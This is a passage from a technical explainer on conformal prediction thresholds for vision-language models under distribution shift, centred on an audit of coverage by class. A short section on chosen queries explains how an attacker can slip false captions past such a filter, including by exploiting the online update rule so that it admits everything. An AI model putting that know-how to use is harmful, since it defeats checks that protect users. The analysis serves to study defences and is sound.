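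The guarantee holds only if the true shift is no larger than ρ, and Cauchois and colleagues describe their procedure for choosing a plausible ρ as heuristic. No finite ρ covers a source whose distances fall in a range that the calibration source never produces, so this method can also fail on the sketches.

### Auditing the model on new data

Ordinary calibration on labelled data from the new source restores the marginal guarantee, however poorly the model performs there. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, treat such recalibration as an upper bound that systems without labels from the new source cannot reach.

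Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use a small labelled sample for a second purpose as well. Their method works in three steps:

1. Split the labelled sample from the new source into two parts.
2. On the first part, train an audit model to predict whether the original classifier's answer is correct. Its inputs can include the image and the classifier's own confidence.
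3. On the second part, calibrate prediction sets that take the audit model's output into account.

For example, with two classes, if the classifier predicts "edema" and the audit model estimates a 60% chance that this is correct, the new class probabilities are 60% for edema and 40% for no edema. The usual conformal threshold is then applied to a score based on these probabilities. Because the second part is exchangeable with future inputs from the new source, the marginal guarantee holds even if the audit model is poor. A good audit model produces larger sets for difficult images, so that errors aren't concentrated among them.

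Another version calibrates with groups that the audit model forms, such as images where the classifier has at most a 70% chance of being right. Coverage within these groups is guaranteed. Coverage within the groups that a perfect audit model would form can fall short of 1 − α by up to

(1 + α) × (share of images in the wrong group) / (share of images in the true group)

At α = 0.10, if a tenth of the images are truly unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all images, the shortfall could be as much as 22 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues name the quality of the audit model as the main limitation, since it learns from only part of an already small sample.

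### Adapting to a shift or detecting it

In most uses of conformal prediction, a correction that restores coverage after a shift is an improvement. When the goal is to flag out-of-distribution queries, the correction can also stop detection from working, because a threshold calibrated on shifted inputs no longer flags them.

Suppose a system calibrated on photographs starts to receive sketches, and the true captions of sketches have a mean distance of 0.70, two standard deviations above the mean for photographs. The old threshold of 0.682 rejects 64% of them. Recalibrating on sketches raises the threshold to 0.782, which rejects the intended 5%. But false captions for photographs also have a mean distance of 0.70 in this example, so if the system applies the new threshold to every query, it admits 95% of those false captions.

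Whether the 64% rejection rate was a fault depends on how the model performs on sketches. If it labels them reliably, the rejections were false alarms. If it doesn't, the rule was giving a useful warning. Matching pairs from the new source cannot settle this, and the user also needs non-matching ones. Here are two possible shifts in the two-normal example, both of which raise matching distances by one standard deviation:

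| What changes | TPR and FPR, old threshold (0.682) | TPR and FPR, recalibrated (0.732) |
|---|---|---|
| All distances rise | 74% and 9% | 95% and 36% |
| Only matching distances rise | 74% and 36% | 95% and 74% |

In the first case, the model separates true captions from false ones as well as before, and recalibration restores the original performance. In the second, the model separates them less well, and recalibration hides this by accepting most of the false captions. Both shifts have the same effect on matching queries, so the conformal guarantee cannot be used to distinguish them.

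Someone therefore has to decide which shifts are harmless. A hospital might want its system to accept images from a new machine but flag X-rays of children if its model was trained only on adults. The hospital could add images from the new machine to the calibration set and leave children's X-rays out. Whether to flag the layperson's description of an enlarged heart is a similar choice, and Kumar and colleagues wanted to flag such wording even when it was true.

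With automatic corrections, no person makes this choice. Likelihood-ratio weighting raises the threshold for whatever has become more common. The online update loosens the rule after any run of rejected matching queries, whether or not the model is reliable on them. One solution is to use two checks. The first determines which captions fit, using a threshold that is updated for approved changes. The second compares incoming data with the frozen original calibration set and alerts a person when they start to differ.

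Detecting a difference also does not prove harm. Zhou and colleagues train their audit model to predict the classifier's failures instead of the shift, because shifts differ in how much they affect performance. Unlike a frozen check, their approach needs labels.

### Queries chosen to be admitted

All these methods treat queries as random. Someone trying to get a false caption past the filter will search for one with a small distance, so the query is not exchangeable with any data collected beforehand. The ordinary guarantee still holds, because it only limits the rejection of matching queries, but it offers no protection against such captions.

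Someone can often get a false caption accepted just by trying several. At α = 0.05 in the two-normal example, a random false caption passes 36% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 99% if their distances are independent. Calibrating on non-matching queries helps if the number of attempts is limited. With an FPR bound of β per caption, the chance that any of ten captions passes is at most 10β, provided that each caption, before one is chosen, is exchangeable with the collected false captions. Keeping the total at 5% requires β = 0.005 and at least 199 non-matching calibration queries. Exchangeability fails if an attacker can compute the distances and writes captions to pass the test.

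An attacker can also alter the image slightly. Adversarially robust conformal methods assume a limit on the size of the alteration and guarantee the error rate for every alteration within it, if the original query was exchangeable with the calibration data. The basic idea is to work out how far an alteration can move the score and shift the threshold by that amount. If all embeddings have length 1 and the attacker can move the image embedding by at most 0.05, the cosine distance changes by at most 0.05. To keep the FPR at 5%, the user lowers the threshold from 0.618 to 0.568, and the TPR drops from 64% to 26%. To protect matching queries from being pushed over the threshold at α = 0.05, the user raises it from 0.682 to 0.732, and the FPR rises from 36% to 74%. The limit usually applies to pixels, though, and it is difficult to prove how far a small change in pixels can move a large network's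 embedding.

Weighting can handle some chosen queries. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses feedback covariate shift, where the distribution of the test input depends on the data already collected, as when a researcher uses past results to pick the next experiment. Computing the weights requires knowing how the input was chosen. The researcher knows this, but the target of an attack usually does not.

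The long-run bound of Gibbs and Candès holds even when an opponent chooses the sequence, but it too counts only wrongful rejections. The opponent can also exploit the update rule. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, eleven wrongful rejections in a row push αₜ below zero, and the filter then accepts every caption. Someone could cause this by submitting true captions for very unusual images and waiting for a reviewer to confirm that they match, then send a false caption through. After the next few confirmed matches, the filter would start rejecting captions again, and the recorded error rate would still converge to 5%.

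## How well do calibrated thresholds hold on shifted images?

Thresholds calibrated on ordinary photographs usually reject too many true labels when the images change, and the size of the error depends strongly on the score. In an August 2026 audit, Sharma and Dutta aimed for 90% coverage. One common score still covered about 86% of true labels on sketches, while another covered as few as 29% on photographs chosen to be difficult. In some classes, the true label almost never passed the threshold, which the averages did not show. One correction that needs no labels brought average coverage on sketches back to about 90%, but coverage in the worst classes improved only with labelled sketches.

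### What label sets show about single queries

The audit measures coverage, the share of images whose prediction set includes the true label. Coverage equals the TPR of an admission rule with the same score, so at 86% coverage the rule would reject 14% of true captions instead of 10%. The test images all belong to listed classes and differ from the calibration images only in style, quality or difficulty.

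Set sizes give a rough estimate of the FPR. With 1,000 labels, each image has 999 false ones. On sketches, CLIP's sets averaged 26.7 labels under one of the scores and included the true label 86% of the time, so about 2.6% of the false labels passed. On ordinary photographs, the same threshold gave sets averaging 11.5 labels, or an FPR of about 1.1%. Both error rates were worse on the sketches. Most of the 999 false labels are easy to reject, such as "toaster" for a sparrow, so these figures are a poor guide to the FPR for captions with one wrong detail.

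The simplest score in the audit is LAC, named after the least ambiguous classifier. It is 1 minus the softmax probability of the label:

LAC(y) = 1 − p(y)

LAC is the closest to the plain cosine rule, because it applies one fixed cutoff to how well a single label fits. But LAC measures fit by softmax probability, which, unlike cosine distance, also depends on the other labels in the list. Sharma and Dutta did not test raw cosine distance, so their percentages do not apply to it directly.

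Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a different score, which adds up the probabilities of all labels that are at least as probable as the one in question:

APS(y) = sum of p(j) over all labels j with p(j) ≥ p(y)

Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.90 for LAC and 0.95 for APS. Given a sketch of a sparrow, the model assigns 0.30 to "gull", 0.20 to "owl", 0.15 to "finch", 0.12 to "wren" and 0.08 to "sparrow", with the rest spread over other labels. The LAC score for "sparrow" is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, so LAC rejects the true label. The APS score is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.85, so APS admits it. When the model is uncertain, its probabilities are spread over many labels, so APS admits many of them before their sum reaches the threshold.

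This doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. If it assigns 0.97 to "gull" and 0.02 to the true label, "sparrow", the APS score for "sparrow" is 0.99 and both scores reject that label.

### Average coverage by score and type of shift

Sharma and Dutta compared CLIP with SigLIP and with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on other web data. They set thresholds at α = 0.10 on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, repeating this for ten random splits. They applied the thresholds to four other collections without recalibrating. ImageNet-V2 is a fresh collection of similar photographs, ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 classes each, so for these two they calibrated and tested with those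 200 labels.

The table gives the coverage of APS, which should be 90%.

| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

LAC did much worse. It covered 77% to 84% of true labels on the sketches and only 29% to 45% on ImageNet-A, where it would reject more than half of the true captions. The audit also tested RAPS, a version of APS that adds a small penalty for each label further down the ranking, so that sets stay small. Averaged over the three models and four collections, the scores compare as follows:

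| Score | Coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 69.8% | 2.0 |
| RAPS | 81.8% | 4.3 |
| APS | 84.2% | 9.6 |

APS gets its higher coverage by including more labels, most of them false. No model was best on every collection. OpenCLIP had the lowest coverage of the three models on renditions, according to Sharma and Dutta's figures, although they describe it as the most robust there.

The study also varied the strength of the shift by adding noise, motion blur and JPEG compression to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. From the mildest to the most severe level, average APS coverage fell from 90.5% to 86.6% for CLIP, from 88.4% to 75.6% for OpenCLIP and from 88.5% to 70.0% for SigLIP. SigLIP was the most accurate of the three on ordinary photographs, but its coverage fell the most. Under the strongest noise, the APS sets grew to between 146 and 271 labels and still missed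 the true label too often.

SigLIP's scores need to be converted before they can be used with APS, because SigLIP gives each label a separate probability and these do not add up to 1. When Sharma and Dutta summed the unconverted probabilities, the average prediction set on sketches contained 940 of the 1,000 labels. Converting the scores with softmax reduced this to about 9, and all the SigLIP results above use softmax.

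### Classes that almost never pass

An average coverage of 86% could mean that every class lost four points, or that most classes kept their coverage and a few lost all of it. It is hard to tell which on ImageNet-Sketch, which has only about 50 images per class. With so few images, some classes will have low measured coverage by chance even if true coverage is the same for every class.

Sharma and Dutta therefore simulated how low the worst class's coverage could fall by chance. They assumed that every class had a true coverage of 90%. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew 50 random results per class and recorded the lowest coverage of any class. The lowest coverage was below 70% in at most 2.5% of the runs, so they used 70% as a floor. A single class with a true coverage of 90% has about a 1 in 57,000 chance of falling below that floor.

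On the real sketches, between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70% with each model, and the worst classes had zero coverage. The lower average coverage does not explain this, because if every class had a true coverage of 86%, only about one class in 1,000 would be expected to fall below 70%.

The audit also reports that 41% to 44% of classes were below the 90% target, but this is much weaker evidence. With 50 images per class, about 38% would measure below 90% by chance even if every class had exactly the right coverage. On renditions, which have about 150 images per class, the floor is higher, at 79%, but only 1% to 7% of classes fell below it.

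Coverage can also fail for individual classes without a shift, because the marginal guarantee averages over classes. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, APS coverage was about 20% for the worst class. On Stanford Cars, a collection of 196 car models, CLIP's coverage was 90.2% overall but 18% for the worst class when the calibration and test images came from the same source. On photographs of 101 kinds of food, which all three models recognised well, almost no class fell below the floor.

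Blurring the food photographs reduced OpenCLIP's overall coverage to 80.7% and left 52% of classes below the floor. With SigLIP, 18% of classes fell below it. CLIP's coverage rose to 93.1% because its probabilities became more spread out, which enlarged the APS sets from 1.6 to 11.8 labels. A shift therefore adds to the differences in difficulty between classes, by an amount that depends on the model.

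Larger models do not solve the problem. The largest CLIP model in the audit classified 61% of sketches correctly, compared with 48% for the smallest, but its overall coverage was still about 85%, and 11% of classes were below the floor. Training data made little difference either. Across six models of the same size trained on different collections, the share of classes below the floor ranged from 10% to 15% and was highest for the model with the smallest prediction sets.

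### Why the photographs did not reveal which classes would fail

Results on photographs were poor predictors of which classes would have low coverage on sketches, so they give a user little help in deciding in advance which classes to distrust. For CLIP, a class's coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, but only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs. Across all three models, the correlations for accuracy, coverage, confidence and true-label probability on photographs ranged from 0.06 to 0.19.

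A model may recognise one class by its colour and another by its outline. Both cues could work equally well on photographs, but only the outline remains in a pencil sketch. Accuracy on photographs would then not show which class is harder for the model to recognise in a sketch.

Unlabelled sketches don't identify the failing classes either, because they show which labels the model predicts but not which true labels it misses. If the model labels every sketched sparrow a gull, the user sees many gull predictions and can't tell that some of them are sparrows. Sharma and Dutta tested each measure separately and note that a more complex predictor might still find the failing classes from the photographs.

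The overall figure looks acceptable mainly because APS nearly always includes the true label when the model ranks it first. Coverage was 97% to 99% in those cases and 65% to 75% when the top label was wrong. CLIP ranked the true label first for 48% of sketches, and its coverage of about 86% is the average of the two groups. In the failing classes, the true label typically ranked between fifth and ninth, so a slightly looser threshold would not recover it.

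At a much looser threshold (α = 0.001), CLIP's coverage for its worst class on sketches was still only 31%, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. An admission rule using this threshold would accept about 45% of false labels.

### A more favourable result for APS

Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) were more optimistic about APS in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* They tested 17 image models, including CLIP, after calibrating them on ImageNet with the same 90% target. The table compares their APS results for a small CLIP model with those of Sharma and Dutta.

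| Test images | Coverage, Fillioux | Worst class, Fillioux | Coverage, Sharma and Dutta |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 86.4% | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 90.0% | 29.3% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 93.0% | 60.4% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 91.2% | 0% | 81.7% |

In these tests, Fillioux and colleagues trained a new classification layer on top of the frozen image encoder instead of comparing images with captions. This makes the task easier because the layer learns from labelled images. They do not make clear whether they trained it on ImageNet or on the shifted collection in each test. If they trained it on sketches, for example, the test sketches would have been closer to its training data than they were for Sharma and Dutta's zero-shot models.

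Their abstract's claim that APS does not violate the marginal guarantee in several challenging settings is too strong, since APS's coverage for CLIP on ImageNet-V2 was 86.4%, slightly below LAC's 87.7%. On ImageNet-A, though, APS reached 91.2% and LAC only 64.8%. Both studies found that APS maintains coverage much better than LAC on these difficult photographs, and that it does so by enlarging the prediction sets. In Fillioux and colleagues' test, CLIP's average APS set grew from 9.5 labels on ImageNet to 39.4 on ImageNet-A.

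The two studies also agree that coverage can be much lower for some classes than it is overall. Every model that Fillioux and colleagues report for ImageNet-A had at least one class with zero coverage, whichever score they used. This includes CLIP, whose overall coverage was 91.2%. Chance contributes to these zeros because some ImageNet-A classes have few images. The sketches are better evidence, and their worst class had 29.3% coverage when overall coverage was exactly 90%.

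### Rebalancing the labels with Conf-OT

A model that misreads sketches may use some labels too often and others too rarely. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, correct this imbalance without labels for the test images. Their method, Conf-OT, is based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities between places at the lowest total cost. It works on a batch of images:

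1. Put the calibration and test images into one table, with a row for each label and a column for each image. Fill it with positive numbers that grow with the similarity between label and image.
2. Rescale each row so that its total matches the share of that label in the calibration set.
3. Rescale each column so that all images have the same total. This disturbs the row totals, so repeat both steps, three times in all.
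4. Treat each column as the new probabilities for that image. Compute LAC or APS scores from them, set the threshold on the calibration images and apply it to the test images.

Suppose there are two labels, "sparrow" and "gull", and half of the calibration images show sparrows. In a batch of four images, the model gives "sparrow" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 1, but they should add up to 2 to match the calibration images. The first row step therefore doubles the sparrow row and multiplies the gull row by two thirds. After the column step, the sparrow probabilities are 0.67, 0.56, 0.43 and 0.25, so "sparrow" now ranks first for two of the images, up from none.

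Conf-OT uses the calibration labels only to count how common each class is, and otherwise treats calibration and test images alike, which is meant to keep the two exchangeable. The treatment is not perfectly symmetric, since the class shares come from the calibration images alone, but coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90% in the paper's main tests.

Those tests covered 15 image collections, and each used calibration and test images from the same collection. For one CLIP model, Conf-OT reduced the average APS set from 9.9 to 7.6 labels. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues state that the guarantee still requires exchangeable data, so they do not claim that Conf-OT corrects for a shift between calibration and use.

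Sharma and Dutta calibrated the method on photographs and tested it on sketches. Overall coverage rose from about 86% to between 89% and 90% for all three models. For CLIP, the average shortfall per class fell from 6.8 to 3.7 percentage points, but coverage for the worst class was still zero. Worst-class coverage stayed at 2% or less in every setting they tried, and running the original researchers' code also gave zero.

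This may be because each rescaling multiplies a label's whole row by a single factor. If a class receives enough probability from the photographs in the batch, its factor does not rise, even if the model misclassifies every sketch of that class.

### Separate thresholds and the cost of labels

Sharma and Dutta also tried giving each class its own threshold. Thresholds set on photographs raised the worst class on other photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%, but the worst class on sketches stayed at zero. The thresholds classes needed on photographs were almost unrelated to those they needed on sketches, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. About 55% of classes needed a higher threshold on sketches.

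Clustered calibration pools classes into groups so that each threshold is calibrated on more images. It did not raise coverage for the worst class either, so having too few photographs per class was not the only problem. The table shows the main results for CLIP on sketches, with APS and a 90% coverage target.

| Method | Data from the sketches | Coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
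| One threshold | none | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Class thresholds from photographs | none | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered calibration | none | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Class thresholds from sketches | labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Another attempt treated the model's predictions for the sketches as true labels and calibrated a threshold for each predicted class. Coverage fell to between 61% and 71%, and 36% to 57% of classes dropped below the floor. The predicted labels are wrong most often for the classes that need a different threshold.

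Only real labels for the sketches substantially raised the worst class's coverage, which reached 75%. Sharma and Dutta describe this as still short of the target, but that may be too harsh. Even if every class had a true coverage of exactly 90%, the lowest measured coverage among 1,000 classes would typically be about 74% with 50 test images per class, and lower with fewer.

The main drawback of setting a threshold for each class is the number of labelled images it requires. At α = 0.10, a class needs at least nine calibration images before its threshold is finite. With five or fewer per class, every prediction set therefore contained all 1,000 classes. Coverage for the worst class was 41% to 46% with ten labelled images per class, and 50% to 55% with 15 per class, or 15,000 labelled sketches in total.

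Chance accounts for most of these low figures too, as in the earlier example with 19 distances. About one class in 1,000 should have a true coverage below 63% with 15 labels per class, or below 50% with ten. Testing on a limited number of images lowers the measured minimum further.

A user with few labelled images can also use the same ones to both adapt and calibrate a classifier, as in the medical study described earlier. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) do this in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*. Refitting the classifier for every candidate label would be slow with a long list, so they first use CLIP to discard the unlikely labels. On ImageNet this takes about 30 milliseconds per image. The method still requires labelled images that are exchangeable with the new ones.

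### Giving more weight to similar images

Localized conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration scores from images that resemble the test image, which seems sensible when the calibration set contains a mixture of images. It also adjusts the error level so that the marginal guarantee still holds for exchangeable data. With CLIP, an obvious measure of similarity is the cosine between the two image embeddings.

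In *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) tested four CLIP models on nine collections, with 1,000 calibration images each. Weighting by this raw cosine did not reliably shrink the prediction sets, and it enlarged them on several collections.

Raw cosines may simply make the weights too equal. Suppose one calibration image has a cosine of 0.8 with the test image and another has 0.6. The more similar image then gets only a third more weight. Fuchs and colleagues therefore passed the cosines through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps weights close to zero until the similarity is high:

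weight ∝ 1 / (1 + exp(−m(cosine − τ)))

At m = 30 and τ = 0.9, both within the range searched, the more similar image gets nearly 400 times as much weight. This change made the sets smaller, though often only slightly. For one CLIP model on photographs of aircraft, the average APS set fell from 18.1 to 17.4 labels.

The average gap between each class's coverage and the target hardly changed, but the worst class improved on some collections and got worse on others. The calibration and test images came from the same collections, so these results do not show how the method behaves under shift.

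### Deferring images with large sets

A system can use the size of the prediction set to help decide which images to defer to a person. On the sketches, sets of more than 100 labels contained the true label only 59% to 85% of the time, while sets with a single label did so about 89% of the time or more. Sharma and Dutta tried keeping only images with sets of at most five labels, both with ordinary APS and after Conf-OT.

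| Model | Images kept, APS | Coverage, APS | Images kept, with Conf-OT | Coverage, with Conf-OT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47% | 88.0% | 45% | 91.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 62% | 89.6% | 61% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP | 74% | 90.4% | 74% | 92.2% |

With ordinary APS, deferring sketches to a person based on set size raised CLIP's coverage by less than two points, and the person would have to examine more than half of the sketches. Combining this with Conf-OT worked better, but neither version has a coverage guarantee, because the remaining images are no longer a random sample. Deferring the images with the lowest top probability worked about as well as using set size.

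Deferral also does not restore coverage for a class that has none. Every image of that class that the system keeps has a prediction set without the true label. The rule can only send images to a person, and only when their sets are large, so the system keeps confident mistakes, which have small sets.

### Calibrating on harder images

When no labelled images exist from the new source, a user might calibrate on another difficult collection. Sharma and Dutta tested this with ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and the sketches. For CLIP, a threshold calibrated on ImageNet covered 85.9% of true labels on the sketches, and one calibrated on ImageNet-V2 covered 87.8%. A threshold calibrated on the sketches covered 92.9% on ImageNet and 91.9% on ImageNet-V2. The other two models showed the same pattern.

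Calibrating on harder images kept coverage above the target, but the looser threshold lets more false labels through. It is also difficult to tell which collection is harder before the new images have labels. For example, a threshold from sketches is not guaranteed to be loose enough for blurred photographs. The method also corrects only average coverage, and Sharma and Dutta found that the worst classes still needed labels from the new images.

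### Adding labels after calibration

The list of labels can change while the images stay the same, since a CLIP user only has to type a new caption to add a label. Sharma and Dutta calibrated with lists of 250, 500 or 750 classes, then extended each list to 1,000. The test images still came from the original classes, so none of the added labels was correct for any of them.

Adding 250 labels lowered LAC's coverage by under two points from about 90%, adding 500 lowered it by about five points, and adding 750 lowered it to between 78% and 80%. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability assigned to the new labels reduces the true label's share. If the true label had a probability of 0.15 and the new labels receive half of the total, its probability drops to 0.075. A cutoff of 0.10 then rejects it, even though the image matches the true label exactly as well as before.

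APS lost at most 3.7 points of coverage. APS counts only labels ranked at or above the true one, so adding a label below it cannot raise the true label's score. Recalibrating with the full label list restored coverage for both scores.

Plain cosine distance avoids this problem because a caption's distance from an image does not depend on any other caption. The scores that separate unknown images better, such as maximum concept matching and NegLabel, compare each image with a list of labels, so changing the list requires a new threshold even when the images stay the same.
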